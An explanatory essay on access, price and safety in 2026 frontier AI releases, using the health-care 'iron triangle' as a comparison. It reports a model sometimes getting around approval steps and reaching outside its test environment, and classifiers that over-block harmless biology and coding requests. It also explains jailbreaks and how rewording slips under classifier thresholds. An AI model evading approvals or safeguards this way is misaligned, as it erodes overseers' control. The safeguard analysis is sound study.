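# Access, price and safety in the release of frontier AI models

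## What do access, price and safety mean when a frontier model is released?

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The company that builds one has to decide who may use it, what they pay and which uses to block. On 9 June 2026 the American developer Anthropic released one underlying model in two versions. It sold Claude Fable 5, which blocked requests on some topics, to everyone. It sold Claude Mythos 5, which had some of those blocks lifted, to a small group of vetted cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers. Both versions cost the same, so customers could not pay to have the blocks lifted and had to pass the vetting.

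A model is a large set of numbers, called weights, that the developer adjusts during training until the model does useful work. Anyone who has the weights and enough computing power can run the model and alter it. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download. Anthropic does not release its weights. It offers hosted access, in which people type into a website or app, or their software sends requests through an application programming interface (API), and they receive only the model's answers. Customers pay by the token, a piece of text that is often part of a word. Fable 5 costs $10 per million input tokens (what the customer sends) and $50 per million output tokens (what the model writes).

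A safeguard is any measure to prevent misuse of a released model or harm by the model itself. Fable 5 relies heavily on classifiers, smaller AI systems that read requests or answers and block those they classify as risky. Its classifiers cover hacking, biology and chemistry, and distillation, which means training a rival model on another model's answers. When a classifier fires, the system sends the request to a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, and tells the user. This switch is called a fallback. A false positive is a harmless request that a safeguard blocks, and a false negative is a harmful one that it lets through. Anthropic tuned its classifiers to err towards false positives, and reported that they fire in fewer than 5% of sessions on average.

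Much of the difficulty comes from dual use, where the same knowledge or request serves harmless and harmful ends. An engineer trying to repair a software flaw and a thief trying to exploit it may ask the same thing. Some people also try to evade the classifiers. A jailbreak is a way of wording or arranging requests that gets past a model's safeguards. A universal jailbreak works across a class of harmful tasks, while a narrow one extracts a little information in particular circumstances.

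### Access

Wider access can mean more people, more places, more tasks or more use, and a release can widen one of these without the others. Fable 5 was open to anyone, but at launch Opus 4.8 answered most requests about biology and chemistry in its place. Anthropic planned to include Fable 5 in subscriptions at no extra charge until 22 June, then to require usage credits until it had more computing capacity. Three days after launch, a government order barring foreign nationals forced the company to switch off both versions for all customers, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

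The developer must also make a more basic choice about how much of the system to release. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) replaced the usual contrast between open and closed with a six-level scale based on releases between 2018 and 2022.

| Level | What outsiders get | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Nothing, or at most an announcement | DeepMind's Gopher |
| Gradual or staged | More of the system, step by step | OpenAI's GPT-2 |
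| Hosted | A website or app that takes requests | Midjourney |
| Cloud or API | A connection for their own software, sometimes with limited retraining | OpenAI's GPT-3 |
| Downloadable | The weights, but not every other component | Meta's OPT-175B |
| Fully open | Weights, training data, code and documentation | BigScience's BLOOM |

Further down the table, outsiders can audit and study more, and the developer can control less. Consistent with this, *How Does Access Impact Risk?*, by the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a think tank, concludes that the risk of malicious use rises with access. That conclusion rests on a working group, a survey and interviews, so it doesn't establish how much the risk rises.

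The second level differs from the others because it describes timing. In 2019, OpenAI released GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months, starting with the smallest, and studied possible harms between releases. In 2026, Anthropic staged access by user group instead. Both approaches work only while unreleased weights don't leak. Stability AI began with hosted access to its image generator Stable Diffusion in 2022, and the weights leaked 12 days later.

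Fable 5 and Mythos 5 sit on the same level of this scale because both run on servers the customer never controls. Solaiman separates gated from public access, which captures the vetting for Mythos 5, but the scale doesn't show that Fable 5 answers fewer kinds of question. *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) provides a way to describe this limit. Software is both information that people can copy and a tool that people can use, so a developer can keep the information and let people use the tool only in certain ways.

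Shevlane argues for doing so because withholding pieces of information works badly for dual-use technology. Users know either too little to run it or enough to do anything with it. For example, Microsoft researchers worried about offensive output published a chatbot called DialoGPT without the last piece of code needed to produce text. People who found substitute code online had a complete chatbot, while everyone else had one they couldn't run.

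Structured access therefore needs use controls, which may be technical (a classifier) or procedural (vetting, monitoring, quotas), and controls on modification, so that users cannot remove the use controls. Both are far easier to enforce when the model runs on the developer's own servers, where the developer can also withdraw a capability that turns out to be dangerous. Once users have downloaded the model, the developer has little control over it. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) cites an experiment in which researchers undid the safety training of an open-weight model, Llama 2-Chat 70B, for under $200 of computing.

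One objection is that this lets companies decide who may do what. Shevlane replies that people who download a model freely can use it but have no say over its rules, and that governments or independent bodies could set those rules. That answer depends on how well those bodies work. In June 2026 Anthropic was expanding access to Mythos 5 in consultation with the US government, and in the same week it complained that the government's order against the model had not followed a transparent statutory process. Toh and Jain would have regulators sort systems into three tiers and reserve the most capable for vetted organisations and purposes. Their scheme gives up broad access to frontier models for the sake of safety, and under it Fable 5 could not have gone on general sale.

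### Released and usable

A model can be available but not accessible. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) splits access into resourcing (the hardware and money needed to use the model), technical usability (interfaces, required skill, speed, and limits by age or country) and utility (whether the model does what people need, in their language and format).

The largest gap between a model's release and people's ability to use it comes from the resources needed to run it. Meta let people download the weights of Llama 3.1 405B, but running it on their own machines took at least eight Nvidia H100 chips at about $25,000 each, even at reduced numerical precision. At the original precision and with the longest inputs, it took 12 chips, or about $300,000 before servers and electricity. At the time, GPT-4, whose weights OpenAI never published, cost $10 per million input tokens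 and $30 per million output tokens, with no hardware to buy. The closed model was therefore more accessible to a small university department. The gap was narrower for much smaller open-weight models, which ran on a personal computer.

Solaiman and colleagues observe that a good interface lets people without technical training use a model, including some who mean harm. If an open-weight model is hard to run, that difficulty is in effect a weak, unintended safeguard.

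In June 2026, a biologist could open the app and afford the tokens for Fable 5, but the model fell short on utility because most answers still came from Opus 4.8. In August, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reported about 85% fewer biology fallbacks to weaker models, which mostly helped people with everyday health or classroom questions. Life sciences research questions still went to weaker models after the September update described in Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*. That announcement also gives a rough measure of how much performance a fallback takes away. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of difficult coding tasks, Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9%, while Fable 5.1, the same model behind stricter safeguards, scored 55.8%.

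### Price

Developers advertise a price per token. According to TechRadar's *‘It feels like working with another staff-level engineer’*, by November 2026 Fable 5.2 cost $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, and twice that in a faster mode. But customers mostly want finished work, and the cost of a task also depends on how many tokens the model uses and how many of them it has read before.

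Cole, Dimakis and colleagues (2026) ran 14 models on the 26 long engineering tasks in *OWE-Bench*, eight times each, and added up the charges at list prices. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra used fewer tokens than Fable 5.2 but cost more than twice as much per attempt ($234.63 against $105.08) and had a lower average score (44.2% against 54.6%). The costs are given per attempt because the tasks have no pass mark and results can range from useless to excellent.

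The benchmark also bears on a claim often made by sellers of expensive models, that a higher price per token can mean a lower cost per task. In Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), Anthropic's Dianne Penn promised customers this for Fable 5, which cost twice as much per token as the company's Opus models. Among the later models that Cole and colleagues tested, Opus 5.5 cost $75.70 per attempt, while Fable 5.2 cost about 39% more and scored 13 percentage points higher. Fable 5.2 therefore cost $1.92 per percentage point and Opus 5.5 cost $1.82, which is close to a tie. This is only one benchmark, made of tasks chosen because models did badly on them, and the result might differ for shorter everyday work.

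Fable 5.2 averaged 211 million tokens per task. At $8 per million for fresh input, those tokens would have cost nearly $1,700, sixteen times the actual charge. Most were presumably cache reads, meaning text the system had already processed, for which developers charge much less. An agent, a model that works through many steps on its own, rereads its earlier work at each step. In September Anthropic cut the price of cache reads by 75% and left its other prices, including the advertised one, unchanged. It estimated savings of 25% on typical work and up to about 45% on work by agents, which implies that cache reads had made up a third of the typical bill and up to about 60% of the bill for agents.

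Two customers on the same price list can also pay very different amounts. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) reports eight models' token use on 500 coding problems, with four runs each. The most expensive run on a problem cost about twice as much as the cheapest, so even a customer repeating the same task can't be sure of the bill. Cost also depends on language. According to *The African Language Tax* (2026), the cost of processing texts with the same meaning rises roughly in proportion to the number of tokens the model's tokenizer cuts them into. A hypothetical message that takes 1,000 tokens in English and 2,500 in another language would cost about two and a half times as much to process in that language.

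Subscribers pay a flat fee regardless of these differences, and the developer controls its costs by limiting their usage, which restricts access instead of raising the price.

Besides paying for access, customers may have to accept other burdens. With Fable 5, Anthropic began requiring business customers to let it keep their data for 30 days, to help it find jailbreaks and reduce false positives. It acknowledged that the rule caused real problems with customers, and in September it announced a system that would leave the stored data in cloud infrastructure that the customer controls. Vetting also burdens customers, who must complete paperwork, wait and disclose information.

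### Safety

Safety against misuse depends on how many harmful requests get past a model's safeguards and how much work that takes. One of Anthropic's outside testers sent Fable 5 single harmful requests about cyberattacks, both plain and using 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques, and the model complied with none. Attackers who keep sending requests are harder to stop. The UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards a universal jailbreak in a brief first test. Anthropic doubts that anyone can rule such jailbreaks out, and aims to make them slow and expensive enough that it can catch them before people use them at scale.

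A model can also do harm that nobody asked for. It may deceive its user, ignore a limit, or try to access systems outside its task. Anthropic tests for this separately, and reported a low level of such behaviour in Mythos 5, similar to Opus 4.8. It expected the same of Fable 5, which has the same underlying model. Mythos 5.1 was less likely than Mythos 5 to reach outside its test environment when given an impossible task, though it still sometimes got around approval steps. Classifiers that look for dangerous topics offer little protection against a model that mishandles an ordinary request, and vetting customers does not change how the model behaves. Anthropic also acknowledged that its automated audit gave it less visibility into very long work and into several agents working together, though long independent work is a large part of what it sells these models for.

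### The question

The three aims can improve together over time. Between June and November 2026, Fable's price per token fell by a fifth, its classifiers blocked fewer harmless requests, and the model became more capable. But a more capable model is more useful to an attacker, so if the safeguards don't improve, the public may be less safe than before.

The harder question is whether access, price and safety conflict when the technology and budget are fixed. If a developer could improve one without worsening another, using the same model, staff and computers, the release was wasteful. Once that waste is gone, any further improvement in one must worsen at least one of the others. The answer for a particular release therefore depends on how much waste it contained, which outsiders can rarely judge. For example, Anthropic's September update reported about 60% fewer interventions by its cybersecurity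 safeguards, and attributed this partly to now allowing Fable 5.1 to look for software vulnerabilities. Part of the reduction therefore came from better classifiers and part from a decision to permit more, and the published figure does not separate them.

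## Does the health-care trade-off among access, cost and quality apply to AI models?

In *Medicine's Dilemmas* (1994), William Kissick, a physician who had helped draft the legislation for Medicare, the American public insurance programme for older people, argued that no society has the resources to provide all the care its people could use. His "iron triangle" consists of access, quality and cost containment, and improving one means sacrificing one or both of the others. When he wrote, the United States spent 14% of its gross domestic product on health care, and some 40 million people had no insurance. In *Testing Kissick's Iron Triangle*, Beauvais, Kruse and colleagues (2021) quote his remark that guaranteed access for everyone "is ultimately a tax policy". They also point out that he never clearly defined quality, and much of the later disagreement comes from the lack of a definition.

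Aaron Carroll, a paediatrician who learned the triangle in Kissick's class at medical school, brought it to a wider public. In a 2012 column for the medical journal JAMA, he wrote that a reformer can improve one corner, or perhaps two, only by making the third worse, and that anyone who promises all three is "in denial or misleading you". Physicians for a National Health Program (PNHP), which campaigns for a single public insurer, reprints the column with a rebuttal in *Aaron Carroll repeats meme of access, cost and quality* (2012). Carroll was more cautious in a 2014 New York Times column, where he wrote that improving one aim, "maybe two", would "almost always" make something else worse. *The meme of interdependency of access, quality and cost* (2014) reproduces that column.

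Carroll (2011), in *Health reform and the iron triangle of health care*, uses the Affordable Care Act of 2010 as his worked example. He describes it as a law about access, meant to bring millions more people into insurance at a cost of $938 billion over ten years, which Congress covered with new taxes and spending cuts. Carroll thought the added access was worth the cost. He also credited the law with having a written plan and an official cost estimate, so its sponsors could not hide the sacrifice.

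Lehman (2015), in *The health care ‘iron triangle’ and the Patient Protection and Affordable Care Act*, argued that the newly insured would compete for the same doctors' time, because the law paid for no extra training. Lehman also doubted the promised savings. In a pilot scheme, 32 groups of providers took on some of the financial risk for their patients' care, and their costs still rose by 0.3%. But costs outside the pilot rose by 0.8%, so whether the pilot failed depends on the comparison. Riggs (2015), in a letter to the journal titled *The health care ‘iron triangle’*, asked what the law was being compared with, since access, quality and cost had all been in trouble before it and none was improving. Riggs added that a law of 2,000 pages contains many measures, so one part could widen access at extra cost while another cut waste. Lehman answered, in *In reply*, that the parts affect one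 another, so nobody can call the whole a success by judging each part alone. The law should be judged by its net effect, as Lehman argues, measured against what would have happened without it, as Riggs argues.

### Moving along the frontier and moving the frontier

People use the triangle to support two different claims. The weaker claim is that a system already using its resources well must give up some of one aim to gain more of another. The stronger claim is that no system can ever improve all three. In a 2004 report on competition in health care, the US Federal Trade Commission and Department of Justice accepted the first claim and rejected the second, writing that trade-offs hold "in equilibrium" but are "not always required".

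In a hypothetical clinic, one doctor works eight hours a day and spends two of them on paperwork. In the other six, the doctor can see 18 people for 20 minutes each, 12 people for 30 minutes each, or something in between. These plans form a frontier, the best combinations available with the given staff, budget and methods. Switching from 18 short visits to 12 long ones is a move along the frontier.

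Now suppose that half the paperwork served no purpose. Without it, the doctor has seven hours for patients and can see 19 people for 22 minutes each. The clinic sees more people and gives each of them more time, while the salary bill stays the same. It had been operating inside its frontier, and cutting the waste brought it closer. A new technique can move the frontier itself outwards. If a new test lets the doctor settle in 10 minutes what used to take 20, the clinic can offer combinations of access, cost and quality that even a perfectly run clinic could not have offered before.

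The modest claim is true almost by definition. The practical questions are therefore how far a particular system is from its frontier and how fast that frontier is moving, and the triangle doesn't help answer them.

### What health systems have managed

The American record counts against the claim that a health system can improve access, cost or quality only by making another of the three worse. The Commonwealth Fund, a health research foundation, compared the United States with 19 other mostly rich countries and found that it spent nearly twice as much as its peers and ranked near the bottom on life expectancy and affordability (Medical Economics, 2026). About 27 million Americans, roughly 8% of the population, have no insurance (Commonwealth Fund, 2026). The foundation's *Mirror, Mirror 2024* (Blumenthal, 2024) ranked ten countries and put the United States last overall, on access and on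 health outcomes. The other nine all have universal coverage. Other countries therefore have systems that cost less, cover more people and apparently produce better health, which would be impossible if the United States had already reached the point where improving one of the three requires worsening another.

The rankings also give some support to the modest claim. The country that came first overall was first on outcomes and ninth on access, while the runner-up was first on access and seventh on outcomes. This is the pattern one would expect from reasonably well-run systems that had made different choices, though ranks do not show how large the gaps are. The United States came second on care process, which covers what happens during treatment, so its spending did bring some benefit. KFF's *International Comparison of Health Systems* warns that political, economic and social conditions differ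 between countries. Low American life expectancy is partly due to conditions outside health care, and another country's result does not prove that a given reform would work the same way elsewhere.

On his blog, The Incidental Economist, Carroll replied to critics who cited these countries. He had no doubt that someone building a health system from scratch could do better than the American one, but his claim was about changes to the existing system. He also argued that the critics were choosing a convenient definition of quality. Like them, he judged quality by health outcomes, but many Americans count as part of quality the freedom to choose their doctor, quick access to new drugs, or any screening test they want. Cheaper systems often restrict these things, which is a loss of quality to people who value them.

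Donald Light, a professor who compares health systems, cites the Veterans Health Administration, which treats American veterans, as an existing system that changed. It had provided poor-quality care centred on hospitals and paid for by the procedure. It moved to budgets based on the population of each area and put primary care at the centre. Quality improved, and the agency could treat 30% more veterans within the same budget. Light also cites Germany, where reforms since the 1990s raised coverage from about 94% to 99% while lowering relative costs. He argues that payment by the procedure produces much of the apparent trade-off, because providers profit from doing more and describe it as quality. Light gives no figures for the quality gains, and Carroll could fairly say that such a thorough reorganisation creates a new system. They may disagree less about the evidence than about how much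 a reformer can change before the triangle stops applying.

The best-known alternative to the triangle is *The Triple Aim* (Berwick, Nolan and Whittington, 2008), which argued that health systems should pursue a better experience of care, better health for the whole population and lower cost per head at the same time. Progress on one of these can help or hurt the others. An effective but expensive drug improves care and raises spending, while ending unnecessary tests lowers spending and can improve health. The paper's leading example was congestive heart failure. 40% of Medicare patients hospitalized for it were readmitted within 90 days, although demonstration projects had shown for years that proper management could cut that rate by more than 80%. Fewer readmissions would mean healthier patients and lower spending.

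Hospitals earned money by filling beds, so few pursued this. Berwick and colleagues concluded that the remaining barriers were political and no longer technical. They treat access as a constraint that politics sets from outside, like a total budget, and not as one of their three aims. They also observe that optimising three aims at once logically requires constraints on at least two. The Triple Aim argues that American health care was a long way from its frontier, which is compatible with the modest claim.

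The amount of waste in American health care suggests that access, cost and quality could improve together, but not that anyone will achieve those gains. Acharya (2025), in *Intelligent Healthcare Ecosystems*, cites a 2019 estimate that waste comes to $760 billion to $935 billion a year, about a quarter of health spending. Rediger (2026), in *AI as Administrative Infrastructure*, puts administration alone at 15% to 30% of spending, as much as half of it excess. Rediger explains that the excess persists because insurers invest in systems for denying claims, while providers invest in coding and appeals to win the money back. Both sides protect their income while total costs rise. When a provider does cut waste, the savings often go to someone else. Acharya projects gains in access, cost and quality, but these projections come from a simulation.

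Beauvais and colleagues ran what they believe is the first statistical test of the triangle, on 2,766 American hospitals in 2018. Hospitals that spent more per bed tended to score higher on quality and on access, measured by beds, occupancy and the mix of public and private insurance. The researchers concluded that the data fully support Kissick. That conclusion is too strong, because almost any theory predicts that more money buys more care, and because access and quality rose together even when the equations included cost. In a strict triangle, one would fall as the other rose. The researchers also acknowledge that data from a single year cannot show cause.

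*The iron triangle of health care is not law, but an observation* (Liu, 2012) predicted that new technology would break the triangle in health care, as it had in air travel and computing, which both became cheaper, better and available to far more people. The paper drew on the work of Clayton Christensen, a Harvard business professor who studied how newcomers with simple, cheap products displace established firms. In both air travel and computing, the cheaper product was worse at first and improved with the technology. Southwest Airlines offered low fares without amenities, and the first desktop computers were weaker than the mainframes they later replaced. Medicine also depends heavily on doctors' time, which Lehman calls its most finite resource and which does not get cheaper as computer chips do. On the 2026 figures, the United States has not broken the triangle.

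### Fitting the corners to AI models

In Kissick's triangle, cost means what a whole society spends on care, while the price a patient pays is mainly part of access. Price and access overlap for AI models too, because a price cut also increases access as Solaiman and colleagues define it. Access can conflict with the developer's costs, but customers need not cover all of those costs at once if investors are willing to wait for a return.

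Each extra patient takes up a doctor's time, but serving an extra request to a model costs very little compared with training it. Suppose that a developer spends $1 billion on training and $1 on serving each task (invented figures). With 100 million tasks, it must charge $11 per task to break even. With a billion tasks, it can charge $2. Wider access therefore allows a lower price, whereas the triangle implies that the two conflict. This stops being true when the developer's computers reach capacity. The developer then has to ration them, much as a clinic rations its doctors' time. Anthropic planned to do this with Fable 5's subscribers.

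Safety restrictions work against this economy of scale. Dean Ball, a policy analyst whom Willison (2026) quotes, pointed out that developers recoup much of a frontier model's training cost in the few months before competitors catch up. Delaying a release shortens that period, and limiting a model to a few approved companies shrinks the market that is supposed to pay for $100 billion data centres. The lost revenue has to result in higher prices or less investment in the next model.

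Quality is the part of the trade-off that fits AI models worst. The standard American definition of health-care quality includes safety, so a hospital that infects its patients is a bad hospital. A frontier model can be excellent and still unsafe, sometimes because it is excellent. Leicht's *Cut off* describes how Anthropic announced Mythos, a leading cybersecurity model, in April 2026 and offered it only to a few selected companies. A model that was worse at finding software flaws would not have needed this limit. Antibiotics are the nearest medical parallel, because their use breeds resistant bacteria that infect other people. But hospitals do not normally have to withhold their best treatments from the public for working too well.

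The AI version of the trade-off therefore needs to cover access, cost, capability and safety. Including capability shows another thing developers can give up. Fable 5's fallbacks, for example, reduced capability for the sake of safety, without raising the price or admitting fewer people. If the framework covered only access, cost and safety, the release would look like a success on all three.

Misuse of AI models also harms people who had no part in buying them. In health care, patients can make many trade-offs for themselves. For example, the Federal Trade Commission and U.S. Department of Justice note that some people will travel further for a lower price and others for better care. Patients who choose badly bear most of the consequences. A company that would accept weaker safeguards for a cheaper model is also accepting risk for anyone a hacker attacks with it. Customers' preferences are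 therefore a poor guide to how much safety a developer should provide, and governments have a reason to step in. According to the Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power*, the US administration had favoured light regulation until Mythos appeared. On 2 June 2026 the administration ordered federal screening of selected frontier models for up to 30 days before release.

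Insurers pay most of the cost of insured patients' treatment, so those patients have little reason to economise. AI customers pay for the models they use but do not bear the harm. Health care is therefore likely to spend too much and AI developers are likely to provide too little safety, unless regulation, liability or fear for their reputation counteracts these incentives.

Finally, the frontier for AI moves within months, while an approved drug can stay in use unchanged for decades. Fable's joint gains between June and November 2026 are not evidence against the modest claim, which concerns a fixed state of technology. But they do mean that a developer can sometimes wait a few months for gains it could not get today at any price. A safeguard that was adequate in June may also no longer be enough in November, especially if attackers can download a comparable open-weight model by then.

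### Better technique or a bigger safety budget

Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* is closer to the situation of an AI developer. Redwood is a research organisation that studies how to limit harm from AI systems that may act against their developers' wishes. In its model, a developer will give up only a limited amount of a deployment's usefulness to make it safer. There are two ways to increase safety. Better safety techniques push out the frontier between safety and usefulness, so that the same sacrifice of usefulness yields more safety. A larger safety budget moves the developer along the frontier, because it agrees to sacrifice more usefulness.

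The distinction helps in interpreting the 2026 releases. Anthropic's September update to its cybersecurity safeguards included better classifiers, which were an advance in technique, and a decision to permit more requests, which was, in Redwood's terms, a cut in the safety budget. Customers notice the same improvement either way, but someone worried about attacks would welcome the first change and want to see the reasons for the second.

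Redwood describes two settings in which the model works. In one, the developer is reasonable but rushed, perhaps because a less careful competitor is a year behind. In the other, the developer cares less about the risks than its critics do, but the critics have some leverage. For example, valuable employees might threaten to quit, and the company might agree to changes up to a certain total cost. The employees then pick the changes that improve safety the most within that limit.

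The model also implies that capabilities research can increase the safety budget, because a developer with a bigger lead can spend more on safety. Redwood thinks this effect is weaker than it sounds, because advances leak to competitors through products, hiring, conversation and hacking.

The trade-off model fails when the pressure comes from people with other beliefs or priorities, such as regulators, the public or poorly informed staff. The developer then does whatever satisfies them, and a measure's safety value has much less effect on whether the developer adopts it. Redwood suspects that such cases may matter more than the simple ones. The June 2026 order that led Anthropic to switch off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone may be an example, since nobody would choose that outcome by comparing how much each safety measure reduces usefulness.

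Redwood's model is also limited for questions about access and price because it combines both with capability under "usefulness". A classifier that blocks a tenth of biology questions and a surcharge that drives away a tenth of customers could count as the same loss, although they affect different people. Redwood also focuses mainly on harm that an AI system does on its own initiative. The distinction between technique and budget applies to misuse by customers too, but the measurements would be different.

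### What carries over

The rule that one can pick any two of access, cost and quality does not hold for AI models. Access and price often improve together, there are four goals to balance instead of three, and the frontier keeps moving. Carroll's demand that reformers state what they are giving up still applies, and it is easy to follow. For example, a developer that announces it is blocking fewer requests could say how many it now allows because its classifier improved and how many because it changed the rules.

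Riggs's question also applies to every claim that a release was too strict or too loose. One can compare Fable 5 with the same model without classifiers, with no release, or with a release three months later. The safeguards seem to sacrifice a lot in the first comparison and little in the second.

Berwick and colleagues propose fixing some aims as constraints before optimising the rest. Since third parties bear the harm from misuse, the natural constraint for AI models is a limit on the risk to them. Within that limit, a developer could trade off price, access and capability as its customers preferred. Redwood agrees that a legal cap on risk would lead to efficient choices, but doubts that governments will set a meaningful one. It expects the actual risks to be so high that regulators who believed the estimates would demand something far more drastic than a cap.

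The health-care evidence on waste suggests that improvements that avoid the trade-off are likely to come first where they are profitable. American hospitals did not address preventable readmissions because preventing them lost money. An AI developer loses money when its safeguards block a paying customer's harmless request, so it has a strong reason to reduce these errors. It has less financial reason to stop harmful requests from getting through, because it loses no money on them until someone traces the damage back to the model.

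## What do safeguards cost, and who pays?

Safeguards block some requests, which customers complain about, but they also use computing power, and some depend on records that business customers would rather nobody kept. The size of these burdens, and who bears them, depends largely on how the developer builds its classifiers and how strictly it sets them.

### How a classifier decides

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic builds a classifier. The company writes a constitution, which lists content to allow, such as explanations of high-school chemistry, and content to block, such as advice on acquiring restricted chemicals. A language model then generates requests and answers of both kinds. The researchers translate and reword these examples, disguise some with known jailbreak techniques, and train the classifier to tell the two kinds apart.

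The trained classifier gives each request a score, roughly an estimate of the probability that it is harmful. If the score is above the threshold the developer has chosen, the system blocks the request before the main model answers. Otherwise, the main model starts writing, and at every token a classifier scores how likely the finished answer is to be harmful. The first score above the threshold stops the answer, so one false alarm is enough to cut off a harmless reply.

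When a safeguard blocks a request by mistake, the effect on the user depends on whether the request is refused or passed to another model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 explains that in the company's apps a blocked request goes to an Opus model automatically. Developers who use the API get no fallback by default. Their program receives a refusal and a reason, and they must either write code to handle it or switch on automatic fallback. The difference affected scores in Anthropic's own tests of Fable 5.1. On OSWorld 2.0, which tests whether a model can operate a computer, the model scored zero on any task that a safeguard interrupted. On the other benchmarks, an Opus model finished the interrupted tasks and could still earn points.

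### Why fewer false positives can mean more false negatives

A classifier scores some harmless requests as more dangerous than some harmful ones, so if the developer lowers the threshold to block more harmful requests, it also blocks more harmless ones.

Because harmful requests are rare, even an accurate classifier blocks mostly harmless ones. Suppose a model receives 10 million requests, 100 of them harmful, and a classifier blocks 99% of the harmful requests and 1% of the harmless ones (these figures are invented). It blocks 99 harmful requests and about 100,000 harmless ones, so only about one in a thousand blocked requests is harmful.

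If the classifier flagged 0.05% of harmless requests, it would block about 5,000 of them. To reach that rate, the developer could train a better classifier, or raise the threshold on the old one and miss more harmful requests.

| Invented example | Harmful requests caught | Harmful requests missed | Harmless requests blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old classifier, low threshold | 99 | 1 | About 100,000 |
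| Old classifier, higher threshold | 80 | 20 | About 5,000 |
| Better classifier | 99 | 1 | About 5,000 |

The people those 19 extra harmful requests might hurt cannot find out which change the developer made unless it publishes both error rates.

An attacker does not always get what he needs when a safeguard misses a harmful request. Sharma and colleagues consider a scientific process with many steps, where the attacker gets a detailed answer for 60% of them, the rate their most successful tester achieved. For a ten-step process, the chance of getting all ten detailed answers would be 0.6 to the tenth power, or about 0.6%. This calculation treats the steps as independent and equally hard, which they aren't, and a patient attacker can try again. It also fits a long laboratory process better than misuse that needs only one answer.

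The same paper shows how much the choice of threshold can affect the number of requests a safeguard refuses. The researchers designed a prototype that put resistance to jailbreaks first. They invited 405 people to attack it and offered up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that worked on all ten of their test questions. They estimated that the testers spent over 3,000 hours trying, and nobody succeeded. But the prototype refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, so the company could not have sold it.

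For the next version, the developers first decided how many harmless requests they were willing to block, for example no more than an extra 0.5% of multi-turn conversations in a public collection. They then chose the thresholds that stopped the most jailbreak attempts within those limits. In Redwood's terms, they fixed the safety budget first. This version let through fewer than 5% of a set of automated jailbreak attempts, compared with 86% for the model without classifiers, and raised refusals on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points.

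The refusal rate also depends on how broad the rules are. That version's constitution covered chemical weapons. When the researchers applied the improved method to their earlier constitution, which also covered biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, refusals came to about 1.74% of traffic. Even the 0.38-point increase is uncertain. It amounts to about 19 of the 5,000 conversations sampled, and Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers*, a post summarising the paper, says it was not statistically significant.

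### The safety margin

A developer that is unsure of its classifier can block some requests that it believes are harmless. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes this safety margin for cybersecurity. The classifiers are meant to stop plainly dangerous requests, such as one for a chain of software exploits, and ambiguous ones, such as a request to find vulnerabilities. With the margin, they also block some requests that are probably benign, so only requests that look very clearly safe get through.

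Setting a classifier's blocking threshold low protects against both ordinary mistakes and jailbreaks. Suppose a harmful request scores 0.7 and the threshold is 0.6 (invented figures). An attacker who rewords the request to score 0.5 gets an answer. With the threshold at 0.3, the same rewording fails, but the system also blocks every harmless request scoring between 0.3 and 0.6. Developers can get a similar effect by writing broader rules and retraining the classifier on them.

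Anthropic made Fable 5's margin much larger than in any of its previous launches. It argues that this is why the jailbreaks reported by the end of June were minor, reaching into the margin or slightly past it but not as far as the dangerous behaviour. Even so, researchers at Amazon reported one that made Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities, and their report led to the government order that took the model off sale. Anthropic then trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases, but admitted that the classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging.

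Anthropic had also found that several weaker models, including some of its own, could identify the same vulnerabilities. If that is right, the new classifier interrupted programmers more often to stop something an attacker could have done with another model. It did help to get Fable 5 back on sale, which mattered far more to those programmers than the interruptions did, but it is hard to call that a gain in safety.

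### What Fable 5's users lost

Anthropic reported how often Fable 5's safeguards fired per session. A small error rate per request becomes a larger one per session because a session contains many requests. Suppose that each request has a 0.1% chance of setting off a classifier and that a session contains 50 requests (invented figures). The chance of a session without interruption is 0.999^50, or about 95%, so about 5% of sessions are interrupted at least once. An agent that sends 500 requests per session would be interrupted in about 39% of its sessions.

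Long tasks can lose more work each time a safeguard interrupts them. Kelly, in *Claude Fable 5.1*, quotes OpenAI's warning of 1 September that the safeguards on its new model, Astra, might slow, pause or stop legitimate work, including long-running agent tasks. When that happens through the API, the task ends.

False positives cluster by subject, contrary to the arithmetic's assumption that they occur at random. In another invented example, biologists account for 40 of 1,000 sessions. If all 40 fall back to a weaker model and no others do, the rate is 4%. The developer can truthfully report that its safeguards fire in fewer than 5% of sessions, even though the biologists never get to use the new model.

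Fable 5 came close to this at launch, when its safeguards blocked almost all biology queries. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that the question "What is protein?" set off a fallback the day after launch, though the model soon answered it normally. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) quotes Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who had joined Anthropic the month before, calling the safeguards "a little too trigger-happy for launch".

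One of Anthropic's pre-release tests suggests what biologists were missing. Six biologists, each paired with someone skilled at using language models, had 16 hours with Mythos 5 to plan how to protect rice from an engineered disease. Two of the three teams without a plant disease specialist beat all three teams that had one. Expert graders estimated that such plans would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI. The trial was small, but a tool that does this for a biologist is far more useful than a chatbot that can explain basic terms. It would also be very useful to someone planning an attack, which is why Anthropic blocked it.

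Anthropic defended the launch by saying that the alternative was to hold the model back from everyone for weeks or months while it refined the classifier. That's a fair argument, because compared with a delay, programmers gained a better model and biologists lost nothing, since they still had Opus. The argument gets weaker the longer the broad block stays in place.

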